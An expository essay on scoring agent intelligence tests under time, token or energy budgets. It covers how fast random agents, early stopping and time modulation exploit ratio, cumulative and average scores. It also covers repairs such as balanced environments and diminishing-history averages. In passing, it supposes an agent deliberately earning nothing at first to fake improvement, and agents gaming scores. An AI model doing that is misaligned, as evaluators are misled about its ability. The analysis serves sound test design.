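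The random agent doesn't need to do well everywhere, because the measure adds up rewards from all environments. Suppose that locks with 40 switches have 99 per cent of the weight and the game with two coins has 1 per cent, with a reward of 1 for each success. The competent agent averages 0.995, since it always opens the locks and guesses half the coin tosses correctly. The random agent earns practically nothing from the locks, but the coin game alone gives it an average of 0.0033, so it needs to be only about 300 times as fast as the competent agent to outscore it under v/c. The exploit therefore works even if only a small part of the test is easy to pass by guessing.

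A tester could instead subtract what a random agent would earn, which is the idea behind balanced environments. In the example with the ball, random pressing earns an average of 1/30 per press. After the subtraction, the random robot has an expected score of zero at any speed, and the perfect robot scores 6 in 30 seconds. But a robot that has learned only that the third button is useless, and presses the other two at random, is right half the time and earns 1/60 per press above the baseline. At more than 12 presses a second, it beats the perfect robot, which makes three presses a second. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe warn that "very fast but dull" agents, only slightly better than random, would do well if the tester added up the rewards.

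Luck matters as well, because a random agent's total can be far from zero even when its expected total is zero. Suppose a competent agent takes 100 actions and averages 0.8 per action, for a total of 80. A random agent takes a million actions, each of which wins or loses 1 with equal probability. Its total is typically about 1,000 above or below zero, and it exceeds 80 about 47 per cent of the time. Averaging over many environments would reduce the effect of luck, but a fast agent that was slightly better than random would keep its advantage.

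### How cheap an action can be

A random agent doesn't need to remember past events or read its observations. A score that penalised memory use instead of time would therefore also favour it, and Schaul and colleagues note that most of their arguments apply to other limited resources. The exploit fails if the tester counts actions as the resource, as the ARC-AGI-3 score does, because acting faster doesn't reduce the number of actions.

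With time as the resource, hardware sets a lower limit. A machine that acts a billion times a second is a billion times as fast as a person who acts once a second, but it can't speed up for ever. The effect of this limit depends on the weighting:

- Under v/c, the machine can win unless the person averages at least a billion times as much reward.
- Under the square root, an average about 32,000 times as high is enough for the person to win.
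- If the tester multiplies v by log₂(1 + s), where s is the number of actions per second, the person's weight is 1 and the machine's is about 30. An average just over 30 times as high is then enough.

The logarithm also grows without limit, but a guesser that averaged a thousandth of the person's reward would need about 2^1000 actions a second to catch up, so the exploit would fail on any real machine.

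Testers can also regulate how long each action takes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider a time-out, after which a slow agent gets no reward for that action or the tester takes a random action for it. A time-out only sets a maximum time per action, so it doesn't limit how often the fast agent can act. Fixed time slots would give every agent the same number of actions, but fast agents would have to wait between them, and no slot length would suit both a person and a program that acts in microseconds. A fixed number of interactions without a clock would also remove the advantage of speed, but Hernández-Orallo objects that such a test might last milliseconds or years.

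Checking the answers also takes resources. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) evaluates language models by the expected dollar cost of producing one correct answer. This is the cost of an attempt divided by its probability of success, so a model that costs 10 cents per attempt and is right half the time has a cost-of-pass of 20 cents. The measure is the reciprocal of v/c, and it falls towards zero as attempts get cheaper.

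A program that guessed at random would do extremely well on this measure. Erol and colleagues report results for ten language models from 2024 and early 2025. The lowest cost-of-pass was about $8 per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, and about $2 on the AIME, a school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Both figures assume that a human expert takes over any question on which the expert is cheaper. If each random guess cost a millionth of a dollar, the program would need four guesses on average for a science question and 1,000 for a contest question, so its cost-of-pass would be $0.000004 on GPQA Diamond and $0.001 on the AIME.

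Those answers would be of little use to someone who couldn't tell which guess was correct. If checking a contest answer costs 5 cents, the guesser costs about $50 per correct answer, while the model that charges 10 cents and is right half the time costs only 30 cents. A charge for checking sets a minimum cost per attempt, so guessing faster no longer helps.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, quotes two findings that fit this explanation. The first is that AlphaCode, a system that writes computer programs, solved nearly 0 per cent of problems without retries, over 15 per cent with 1,000 retries and over 30 per cent with a million. AlphaCode doesn't act at random, but its results show how much repetition can help a system that rarely succeeds at the first attempt. The second is that when no program can check the answers, common ways of choosing among many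 attempts stop improving after several hundred attempts. In a reinforcement-learning test, the environment does the checking without using the agent's computing resources and rewards every success, so the hyperactive agent doesn't need to identify which of its actions were good.

Legg and Hutter's rule that no environment may give more than 1 in total reward prevents only some of this multiplication. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 for the first success and nothing afterwards, and a random attempt succeeds with probability 1/1000. A random agent has a 63 per cent chance of finding the reward within 1,000 attempts, and almost always finds it within 10,000. Its total reward can't exceed a competent agent's, but can nearly equal it. If the tester divides reward by the resources used to obtain it, the ratio still grows without limit as the resources used per attempt approach zero.

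### Scores that level off

The remaining assumption is that the score grows without limit as the agent gets faster. Hernández-Orallo claims that "for every function which is increasing on speed" there is a very fast agent with a tiny average reward that gets better and better scores. This is literally true, but a score that rises from 0.0009 towards 0.001 is also getting better. The exploit requires the fast agent to overtake competent agents, and an increasing function guarantees that only if it is unbounded.

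A counterexample is the bounded weight 1/(1 + c), or more generally w(c) = 1/(1 + c/c₀), where the tester chooses c₀, the value of c at which the score is halved. The same weight can be written in terms of speed as s/(s + s₀), where s = 1/c and s₀ = 1/c₀. It rises with every increase in speed, but a random agent can never score above v₀.

If s₀ is 30 exercises an hour in the student example, student 1 scores 0.33, student 6 0.325, student 2 0.32 and student 3 0.20. The two random students score about 0.01 and 0.001, and working faster would barely raise their scores. Hernández-Orallo's doubts that there is a single valid formula still apply, because changing s₀ to 10 exercises an hour would put student 3 ahead of student 2.

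For any weight that never exceeds 1, a competent agent is safe from every random agent with average v₀ if v · w(c) is greater than v₀. With the weight above, this becomes

c < c₀ · (v/v₀ − 1).

If the competent agent averages 0.8 and the random agent 0.01, the competent agent scores higher, however fast the random agent is, as long as it takes less than 79 times c₀ per action, or 79 seconds if c₀ is one second. An agent with the same average that thinks for a day before each action would still lose to a sufficiently fast random agent. The tester could prevent this by raising c₀ to more than 18 minutes, but the scores would then barely distinguish between fast agents. An agent that takes one second per action would score less than 1 per cent more than an equally successful agent that takes ten.

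Subtracting a penalty for resources also caps the score, since v₀ − λc can't exceed v₀. But at λ = 0.2, where the careful agent's score falls to zero, a random agent that uses almost no resources beats it with a score of 0.01. The exploit works again if the tester adds up these net rewards over a period of time. The net reward per unit of time is (v − λc)/c = v/c − λ, so the ranking is the same as under the plain ratio.

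The objection by Schaul and colleagues therefore rules out the ratio and any other weighting that gives speed enough influence, but not resource weighting in general. A fixed budget, which is a weight that drops from 1 to 0 when total resource use reaches T, also limits the benefit of speed, because an agent that finishes a set task within the budget gains nothing by finishing sooner. But if the tester lets agents keep acting until T and adds up their rewards, the number of actions again grows with speed, as it did for the random robot. For this reason, Schaul and colleagues use the average reward in their own fixed-budget test.

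## A fixed budget with reward counted inside it

The second strategy gives every agent the same budget T, set before the test begins, and scores each agent only on the rewards it earns before the budget runs out. An agent gets no credit for resources it leaves unused, so nobody has to decide how much reward a saved second is worth. The tester still has to decide what T counts, how large it should be and how to total the rewards.

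### What the budget counts

Schaul and colleagues want units of time that depend as little as possible on hardware and implementation details, and suggest counting processor instructions. A program then can't raise its score by moving to a faster computer. Suppose a program executes a billion instructions to choose each action. In 100 seconds, it can take 100 actions on a laptop that runs a billion instructions a second, and 1,000 on a server ten times as fast. With a budget of 100 billion instructions, it can take 100 actions on either machine.

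Instruction counts still depend on hardware to some extent. One instruction on a processor built for parallel arithmetic may add eight pairs of numbers, while a simpler processor needs eight instructions. Nobody can count the instructions that a person or a chimpanzee executes. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want one test for animals, people and machines, so they use physical time and accept that a faster computer may help.

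Energy budgets favour agents with efficient hardware and bodies. *On the Measure of Intelligence* considers energy especially relevant to biological systems, and time relevant when an answer is urgent. It also mentions risk, for settings where gathering experience is dangerous. A budget of interactions suits such settings because it limits the number of attempts, but it favours agents that compute for a long time before each one.

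Researchers in black-box optimisation, who search for the best input to a function without seeing its formula, usually budget this way, counting function evaluations (the inputs an algorithm tries) instead of processor time or arithmetic operations. *IOHanalyzer* (2020) calls this a classic assumption of the field. It is reasonable when each evaluation costs far more than the computation used to plan it, as with a crash test.

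Tests of language models often count tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A token usually takes more computation in a larger model, so a token budget favours large models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, had to convert published limits on output tokens, turns or clock time into total tokens to compare them. For two benchmarks, they counted the tokens their own models had used by the point where the published limit would have stopped them.

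A test can also limit two resources at once. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents try to make AI software run faster, allows 12 or 24 hours per task and also limits graphics-processor hours. The processor limit keeps an agent from gaining an advantage by running many processors in parallel, and the time limit keeps it from taking weeks.

### Reward per second is cumulative reward in disguise

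A hyperactive agent can still get a high score under a time limit if the tester adds up its rewards, as the fast random robot did. Scoring reward per second instead doesn't change the ranking, because every agent's total is divided by the same time limit T.

Hernández-Orallo gives an example of students who have half an hour to answer questions. Scoring them by correct answers per hour doubles every total, so student 4, who answers at random, still beats the first three. Hernández-Orallo therefore treats reward per second as a rescaled total with most of the same problems.

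The same holds for a budget of instructions or energy, because a random choice takes little of either. Every agent gets the same number of attempts only when T counts interactions. With any other budget, the tester must divide the reward by a number that grows with the agent's speed, such as the number of interactions or episodes, as Schaul and colleagues do.

As a side effect, averaging makes T matter much less. A student who spent the whole half hour on one exercise and got it right would have a perfect average. The budget would penalise slowness only if the student finished no exercises or had too little practice to learn the subject.

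### Two phases inside one budget

Schaul and colleagues divide the budget between practice and assessment:

1. In the learning phase, the agent plays as many episodes as it likes. Its rewards don't count towards the score.
2. The agent decides when to switch to the evaluation phase, and can't switch back.
3. The environment resets to its starting state.
4. The agent plays until T runs out. Its score is its average reward per completed episode.

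If the agent completes no episode after switching, its score is the reward it has collected in the unfinished episode. If it never switches, it scores zero.

Schaul and colleagues don't specify whether the agent knows T. An agent that knows it can practise until just enough time remains for one episode, since further episodes don't raise the expected average. Its score then depends on a single episode, so luck affects it more. An agent that doesn't know T has to balance the benefit of more practice against the risk of scoring zero.

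The learning phase helps agents that explore. Suppose T is 100 seconds and each episode takes 4 seconds. A cautious agent follows a safe routine that earns 0.5 per episode. An explorer tries different approaches for 60 seconds, averaging 0.2 over 15 episodes, and then earns 0.9 in each of the remaining 10. Its average over all 25 episodes is 0.48, slightly below the cautious agent's. If it ends the learning phase after 60 seconds, it scores 0.9 and beats the cautious agent. Schaul and colleagues argue that an average over all attempts can underestimate agents' intelligence by forcing them to act too carefully.

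If a tester instead measured how much an agent improves, the agent could cheat by hiding its skill early on. An agent that can always earn 0.9 would show no improvement if it played honestly, but an improvement of 0.9 if it deliberately earned nothing at first. An honest learner that rose from 0.2 to 0.9 would show only 0.7. In the two-phase evaluation, a bad start can't raise the score. Schaul and colleagues credit this to the agent's control over the switch, but a switch at a fixed time would also remove the incentive, because early rewards still wouldn't count. The advantage of letting the agent choose when to switch is that different kinds of agents can divide the budget differently.

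The reset prevents another cheat. Without it, an agent could wander through a maze at random until it stood next to the exit, then switch, take the last step and stop. It would get full marks for a success that was mostly luck. After a reset, it has to start from the entrance, so it benefits only if it has learned the way.

An agent can still stop after a lucky first episode, which is a problem with averages in general. A fast agent can also exploit the rule that gives slow agents partial credit for unfinished episodes. Suppose a game gives 5 points in its opening moves and usually takes 4 away before the end. If the environment waits for the agent, the agent can collect the 5 points and then do nothing until T runs out.

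### Many quick tries as a way to learn

An evolutionary method tries many candidate policies, keeps the ones that earn the most and makes altered copies of them. During the search it may look like a hyperactive agent, since it runs many quick episodes and most go badly. Schaul and colleagues explicitly allow it to spend most of its budget this way and then have the tester evaluate the best policy it has found. Fast random action isn't enough, because the agent must also remember what worked and repeat it.

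The evaluation phase also guards against mistaking luck for skill. Suppose the task is to guess ten tosses of a fair coin, and the method tries 1,000 random sequences of guesses. There is a 62 per cent chance that at least one sequence gets all ten right. If the method repeats that sequence in the evaluation phase, the guesses will be right about half the time, as they would be with any other sequence.

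But the two-phase evaluation still gives full credit to blind search whenever it fits into the budget. On the lock with 30 switches, a program that tries the settings in order, a million a second, needs at most about 18 minutes. With T set at half an hour, it finds the setting, opens the lock in every evaluation episode and scores the same as an agent that worked out the setting from clues in two tries. With 40 switches, the search could take nearly 13 days, so only the agent that uses clues would succeed. A budget of 100 interactions would separate the two agents even on the 30-switch lock.

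An agent that plans by reasoning and doesn't learn can skip the learning phase and spend all its time on the evaluation. Reinforcement learners fall somewhere in between and have to judge when more practice is no longer worth the time. Schaul and colleagues present this flexibility as a way to compare very different agents on one scale. The scale also measures how well an agent times its switch from learning to evaluation, which seems fair if the agent knows T but less fair if it has to guess.

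### Waiting for the agent, or moving on

The two-phase evaluation can use a synchronous environment, which pauses until the agent acts, or an asynchronous one, which records a "pass" and continues whenever the agent hasn't decided in time. If the environment advances once a second and an agent needs five seconds to decide, the agent passes four times before each action.

In a synchronous environment, an agent that takes a minute per move can get the same score as one that takes a second, if it completes an episode and has learned as much. Schaul and colleagues prefer the asynchronous version because it penalises slow agents in a way that suits each environment. For example, four passes may cause a crash in a driving game but do no harm in a crossword.

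However, someone has to choose how often the environment sends observations. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that the interval could be a nanosecond or a thousand years, and that an interval of a few seconds seems chosen to suit humans.

### Agents that swap places as the budget grows

Suppose a quick agent and a learner both act once a second, and an episode has ten interactions. The quick agent switches to the evaluation phase immediately, earns 0.5 per interaction and never improves. The learner earns nothing for 60 seconds, then switches to the evaluation phase and earns 0.8 per interaction.

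| T in seconds | Quick agent: total | Learner: total | Quick agent: average per episode | Learner: average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 70 | 35 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| 160 | 80 | 80 | 5 | 8 |
| 600 | 300 | 432 | 5 | 8 |

The totals count rewards from both phases, and the averages follow the two-phase rules. The learner overtakes the quick agent after 160 seconds if the tester adds up all the rewards, but after only 70 seconds in the two-phase evaluation. The ranking therefore depends on both T and the scoring rule.

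Similar reversals occur in real tests. In *PaperBench* (2025), people and OpenAI's model o1 tried to replicate the results of AI research papers. The model scored higher at first, but its score mostly levelled off after the first hour, and the people overtook it after 24 hours of a 36-hour budget. The 24-hour figure probably doesn't apply to current models, since o1 dates from 2024.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four language models between 64 and 4,096 tokens per question and marked unfinished answers as wrong. On the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, three different models took the lead as the limit rose:

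| Token limit | Best model | Correct | Second model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | LLaMA-3 8B | 7.1% | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 4.5% |
| 512 | LLaMA-3 8B | 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 13.6% |
| 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B | 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B | 50.0% |

The differences are statistically significant at 512 and 1,024 tokens but not at 256 or 4,096. If the test kept the usual four options, a program that picked one at random would get about 25 per cent right and beat all four models at 512 tokens. Averaging stops a random agent from gaining from speed, but it doesn't help competent agents that run out of budget before they can answer.

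Many of the models' failures came from running out of tokens. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-OSS led at 4,096 tokens with about 71 per cent. But on the problems that all four models finished, Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7 per cent. Guedes de Souza and Panisson consider both rankings legitimate, since one measures the ability to answer within the budget and the other the ability to answer given enough tokens. (The second comparison covers only the problems that every model could finish, which tend to be easier.)

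They also report that as the limit rises, between 3 and 19 per cent of answers change from right to wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark, even among finished answers. They attribute this to overthinking, but that explanation is doubtful because they set the models to produce the same output every time. Unless the prompt mentioned the limit, raising it couldn't change an answer the model had already finished, so unintended variation between runs seems more likely.

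A larger budget can change the gap between two models without changing their order. *Claw-Eval* (2026) describes a test of two models on 161 tasks with low, medium and high reasoning budgets. GPT-5.4 scored 57.8, 61.5 and 60.2 per cent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.3, 34.2 and 55.9. GPT-5.4 led at every budget, but its lead was 25.5 points at the low budget and only 4.3 at the high one. A test at the low budget alone would have ranked the models correctly but greatly overstated GPT-5.4's lead at the high budget.

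### From a curve to a single number

A fixed-budget test therefore gives each agent a curve of its score at every value of T. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting such curves for language models instead of a score at one budget. Tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, typically allow 64,000 tokens per attempt. When McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million, performance kept improving well beyond the usual limit. They also found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, so a test that keeps its old limit can understate progress.

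*Infrathon* ranks models at each fraction of its budget by the best score each has submitted so far. A best-so-far curve is easy to read because it never falls. But using the maximum favours agents that submit many attempts, so it restores some of the advantage that a fast guesser loses when scores are averaged.

The unit used to measure the budget can also affect which agent ranks higher. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) plots the performance of AI agents and people against the logarithm of the budget. On this scale, switching between its two ways of counting tokens moves a curve sideways without changing its shape, but two agents can change order if their curves move by different amounts. If the quick agent in the example above uses one joule a second and the learner uses two, the learner overtakes at 140 joules, although it needed only 70 seconds.

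Anyone who wants a single number has to decide how much each budget counts. *IOHprofiler* (2018), a tool for comparing optimisation algorithms, can summarise performance as an area under a curve, but it asks the user to specify the budgets. The choice can reverse the ranking even when the range of budgets stays the same. For budgets from 10 to 1,000 seconds, the quick agent always scores 5 per episode, while the learner scores 0 below 70 seconds and 8 from then on:

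- If every second counts equally, the learner averages about 7.5 and wins.
- If every doubling of the budget counts equally, the learner averages about 4.6 and loses.

If each doubling of the time budget counts equally, the range from 10 to 20 seconds has as much influence as the range from 500 to 1,000 seconds. Schaul and colleagues also give small budgets more influence by treating the budget T as part of an environment's complexity.

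### Whether T is arbitrary

Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition of intelligence, and a free parameter would have turned it into a range of definitions. They therefore rejected geometric discounting, which multiplies a reward by a constant factor for each interaction the agent has to wait. With a factor of 0.95, rewards more than about 20 interactions away hardly matter. Whatever the factor, some tasks require more foresight than it allows. The same objection applies to T, because some tasks take longer than any fixed budget allows.

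This is a sound criticism of a universal definition, because no value of T follows from the idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments. But Υ also depends on a free choice, the reference machine, and Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing it can change the relative intelligence of agents. Resource weighting usually needs a chosen constant too. The ratio v/c doesn't, but hyperactive agents can exploit it.

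The objection is weaker when the tester has a particular use in mind, because the use can set the time limit, as in timed chess or emergency surgery. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at both large and small budgets are informative for safety, because they indicate what people with many or few resources could do with a model.

A tester can also avoid choosing T by fixing a target performance and measuring the resources an agent needs to reach it. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016) argues for this approach in optimisation, on the grounds that runtime is the only available measure with a general and meaningful quantitative interpretation. Reaching a target in half the time has a clear meaning in any task, but what it means to double a score depends on the scale. *COCO* measures runtime in function evaluations, so the algorithm's own computation still doesn't count.

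Someone then has to choose the target. In the two-agent example, the quick agent reaches 5 points per episode in 10 seconds and the learner takes 70 seconds. If the target is 8 points, the learner still takes 70 seconds and the quick agent never reaches it. Hansen and colleagues allow several targets and combine the results, but someone still has to choose which targets to include. When two agents' curves cross, neither approach can rank them without such a choice. When one agent scores higher at every budget, any weighting of those budgets ranks it first.

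## Averages, balanced rewards and well-timed stopping

Even with a fixed budget, the score depends on how the tester combines the rewards earned within it. Adding up the rewards favours fast agents, and averaging them removes most of that advantage. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe combine averaging with a new kind of environment, in which rewards can be negative and a random agent's expected total is zero. This works against an agent that acts at random for the whole test, but not against one that acts at random and stops at a good moment.

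### Rewards that run out

Legg and Hutter keep Υ finite by admitting only reward-bounded environments, in which no agent can collect more than 1 in total. A designer can make any environment with rewards between 0 and 1 meet this condition by dividing the first reward by 2, the second by 4, the third by 8 and so on. The first reward is then worth up to half of the maximum total, and the first ten are worth up to all but 1/1024 of it. An agent that needs ten interactions to find the pattern can earn only that last 1/1024 by using it.

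Letting the reward limits shrink more slowly only lengthens the opening stretch that determines most of the total. If the i-th reward is at most 1/(i(i + 1)), the total still can't exceed 1, and about 99 per cent of that maximum is available in the first hundred actions. Every schedule has this problem, because an infinite sum of rewards that can't exceed 1 must reach nearly all its value within a finite number of actions. Hernández-Orallo notes that this may take dozens or millions of actions, and that an agent typically explores during its first actions. According to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, environments that give rewards late also tend to need longer descriptions, so they get less weight in Υ.

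The cap on total reward also makes average reward useless, because the average after n interactions can't exceed 1/n. The total keeps rising for every agent that sometimes succeeds, so a longer test raises a random agent's score when it should make the score more reliable. For example, if rewards halve each time, an agent whose random guesses are right a third of the time expects a total of 1/6 after one interaction, 1/4 after two and almost 1/3 after ten.

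A tester can instead leave the rewards unchanged, give later ones less weight, and divide the weighted total by the sum of the weights. With a discount factor of 0.95 per interaction, the first 20 interactions carry about 64 per cent of the weight over a long test. A program that acts a thousand times a second completes them in a fiftieth of a second, while a person may take a minute. Discounting by elapsed time removes this mismatch, but Hernández-Orallo warns that it lets agents gain by choosing when to act.

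The cap also allows environments that test nothing, such as one that gives a reward of 1 after the first action, whatever it was, and 0 from then on. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe exclude these by requiring environments to be reward-sensitive. After any sequence of actions, there must be two continuations of at most n actions that lead to different total rewards. An agent can then always improve or worsen its result. Some positions in draughts fail this condition because the player will lose whatever they do. Giving more points for losing in 45 moves than in 25 would fix this.

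### Balanced environments

A balanced environment gives rewards between −1 and 1, and a random agent expects a total of zero in it. In the worked example by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a robot faces three cells and has one button for each. A white ball is in one cell, a black ball is in another, and the third cell is empty. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the black ball's cell costs 1, and the empty cell gives 0. The environment chooses among four arrangements with equal probability:

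- empty, white, black;
- empty, black, white;
- white, empty, black;
- white, black, empty.

The first cell never holds the black ball, which gives the robot something to learn even if it can't see the balls. The table adds a robot that watches the white ball to the four in the original example:

| Robot | Share of presses that win | Share that lose | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first button | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
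| Always the second button | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Always the third button | 1/4 | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Follows the white ball | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The random robot's expected reward is zero on every press, whichever arrangements are chosen, because each arrangement has one winning and one losing button.

Negative rewards need not be punishments. In the example, −1, 0 and 1 stand for no bananas, one banana and two bananas, so an ape could take the same test as a robot. More importantly, negative rewards let an agent lose what it has earned, so acting rashly can lower its score.

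For an environment to be balanced, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require a random agent's expected total reward to be zero in the long run, whereas Hernández-Orallo requires it to be zero at every moment and for every constant rate of action. An environment that always gives rewards of 1 for the first interaction, −1 for the second and 0 afterwards satisfies only the long-run version. If the tester stopped it after one interaction, every random agent would score 1. An anytime test, which can end at any moment, therefore needs the stricter version.

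Balancing the rewards removes the advantage of acting purely at random, but a robot can still gain from speed if the tester adds up the rewards. A robot that presses the first button 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 30 per cent of the time averages 0.05 per press, slightly better than random. It needs only 60 presses a second to match the total of a robot that follows the white ball perfectly at three presses a second. A balanced test therefore still needs to divide the total by the number of presses, which gives the first robot 0.05 and the second 1.

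### Stopping while ahead

An average rewards an agent for stopping after a success. Hernández-Orallo adds a seventh student to the six who have half an hour for exercises. Student 7 guesses very fast and stops as soon as one answer is right. If the first right answer comes at the N-th guess, the average is 1/N. The expected value of 1/N is p · ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the chance that a guess is right. With p = 1/100, as for student 4, this is about 0.047, nearly five times what student 4 scores with the same ability.

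In a balanced environment, stopping can turn an expected score of zero into a clearly positive one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an agent that takes one random action and stops if the reward is positive. Otherwise, it keeps acting quickly and at random until its average reward is positive, then stops.

A coin-tossing calculation gives the size of the gain. Suppose each random action wins or loses 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The total moves by 1 at a time, so it is exactly 1 when it first becomes positive. If that happens at interaction N, the agent stops with an average of 1/N. N must be odd, because the agent has won one more time than it has lost.

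The agent stops at N = 2k + 1 only if it is never ahead during the first 2k interactions, is level after them, and wins the next one. The number of such sequences is the Catalan number C(2k, k)/(k + 1), where C(2k, k) counts the ways to choose k wins among 2k interactions. Each sequence has probability 1/2^(2k+1).

| N | Sequences | Probability | Average on stopping | Contribution to the expected average |
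|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.125 | 1/3 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.063 | 1/5 | 0.013 |
| 7 | 5 | 0.039 | 1/7 | 0.006 |
| 9 | 14 | 0.027 | 1/9 | 0.003 |
| 11 or more | | 0.246 | 1/11 or less | 0.008 |

Propp (2026), in *Estimating π with a Coin*, derives an exact value for the share of tosses that are heads when heads first outnumber tails. That share is (k + 1)/(2k + 1). Multiplying it by the probability of stopping at 2k + 1 cancels the factor k + 1, and the expected share becomes

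½ · Σ C(2k, k) / (4^k · (2k + 1)), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum is the standard series for the arcsine of 1, which is π/2, so the expected share of heads is π/4. If heads give a reward of 1 and tails give a reward of −1, a share h of heads gives an average reward of 2h − 1. The random agent's expected average reward is therefore π/2 − 1, or about 0.571.

Waiting for a larger total lowers the expected average reward. *Win Rates at First-Passage Times for Biased Simple Random Walks* (Bruss and Paindaveine, 2025) gives formulas for the expected average reward of an agent that stops when its total first reaches d. It is 2 ln 2 − 1, or about 0.386, for d = 2 and about 0.288 for d = 3. It approaches zero as d grows, because a larger total takes disproportionately longer to reach.

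The best policy does slightly better than stopping at the first positive total. Mathematicians call this problem the Chow–Robbins game, in which a player tosses a coin, stops at will and receives the proportion of heads. Häggström and Wästlund (2012), in *Rigorous computer analysis of the Chow-Robbins game*, prove that optimal play has an expected payoff between 0.792953 and 0.792956, which is equivalent to about 0.586 when the rewards are −1 and 1. Hernández-Orallo gives 0.58 because he starts from the rounded value 0.79.

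The optimal player stops after winning the first toss, continues with two wins and one loss, and stops with five wins and three losses. After 100 tosses, the player should stop with 54 wins but not with 53. Optimal play adds only 0.015 to the expected average. *Analysis of the Chow-Robbins Game* (Lu, 2016) gives an even simpler policy, which is to stop if the first toss wins and otherwise continue until wins and losses are equal. Its expected average is 0.5, because half the players stop with an average of 1 and the rest eventually stop with 0.

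### Why the average rises when the total doesn't

The coin game is fair, so no stopping policy can change the expected total after a fixed number of tosses. If many random agents each have at most ten interactions and stop when first ahead, about 75 per cent of them stop with a total of 1. The other 25 per cent never get ahead and finish with an average total of about −3, so the gains and losses cancel.

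Dividing by the number of interactions removes this balance. An agent that stops early has its gain of 1 divided by a small number, often 1, whereas an agent that falls behind has its losses divided by 10. The expected average across agents is therefore 0.49, even though the expected total is zero.

Speed matters because an agent can't stop while ahead until it has been ahead. Bruss and Paindaveine point out that the number of tosses needed is finite with probability 1 but has an infinite expected value. Most agents get ahead within a few tosses, and a few need an enormous number. The next table follows from the probabilities above and the fact that the expected total remains zero:

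| Interactions available | Chance of not yet having been ahead | Expected average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.49 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.57 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.57 |

An agent with time for only one interaction gains nothing, because it can't choose when to stop. A random agent that acts once a second gets most of the benefit within two minutes, whereas one that acts a million times a second gets it almost immediately. Extreme speed makes the exploit quicker and more dependable, but the expected score hardly rises after the first hundred interactions. An agent that doesn't know when the test will end benefits from reaching a positive average early and then keeping it.

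Competent agents can stop early as well. From the formula by Bruss and Paindaveine for an agent that wins each interaction with probability p, one can calculate what stopping at the first positive total adds:

| Chance of winning | Average if it keeps acting | Expected average if it stops when ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.57 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.93 |

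If every agent stopped when ahead, better agents would still score higher, but by less. If only some did, the ranking could be wrong. For example, a random agent that stops when ahead outscores an agent that wins three times out of four and keeps working.

### Counting less of a silent agent's history

A tester could try to discourage stopping by weighting each reward by how long the agent spent on the action. Hernández-Orallo rejects giving slow actions more weight, because an agent that is sure of a good action would then delay it as long as possible. He also rejects favouring quick actions, since fast mediocre agents would score well again.

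His repair, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also use, is an average reward with diminishing history. Suppose the agent has completed n interactions when the test ends at time T, and took its last action at time t_last. The tester averages only the first n∗ rewards, where

n∗ = ⌊n · t_last/T⌋

and the brackets mean rounding down. As long as an agent keeps acting, t_last is close to T and nearly all its rewards count. When it falls silent, t_last stays fixed while T grows, and the tester ignores more and more of its latest rewards.

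For example, an agent might complete ten interactions in the first second and then do nothing. If the test ends at two seconds, n∗ is 5 and only the first five rewards count. If it ends at ten seconds, only the first reward counts. If it ends at 20 seconds, 10 · 1/20 is 0.5, which rounds down to zero, so no rewards count and the score is 0.

This works well against an agent that stops at the first positive total. Such an agent's total is never positive before its last action. As soon as any time passes after that action, n∗ falls below n and the last reward drops out. The remaining rewards add up to zero or less, whatever T is. An agent that wins its first interaction and stops has n = 1, so its n∗ falls to 0 immediately.

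Hernández-Orallo states five results, of which four are theorems and one is a lemma. They concern agents that don't know T:

1. Under the ordinary average, there are random agents with stopping policies that have a positive expected score in some balanced environment, at every test length beyond a certain point.
2. Under the repaired average, no policy that eventually stops can keep a random agent's score above zero as T grows without limit, in any balanced environment.
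3. Under the repaired average, the score of a random agent that acts at a constant rate tends to zero in every balanced environment, whether or not it stops.
4. Under any scoring rule, an agent should delay its next action exactly as long as its current score is higher than the score it can expect after that action. (This is the lemma.)
5. No policy for timing actions is optimal in every balanced environment.

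The second result holds because n and t_last no longer change after an agent stops, so n∗ is zero once T exceeds n · t_last. But that can take a long time for a fast agent. If it acts a million times in one second and then stops, the tester still counts 277 rewards after an hour, and some rewards count for eleven and a half days. An agent could therefore still get credit for a lucky start in a short test.

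### Slowing down instead of stopping

The repair does not rule out what Hernández-Orallo calls time modulation, in which an agent times its actions to improve its score. Stopping is the extreme case. The second and third theorems cover agents that eventually stop or act at a constant rate, but not agents that keep acting more and more slowly.

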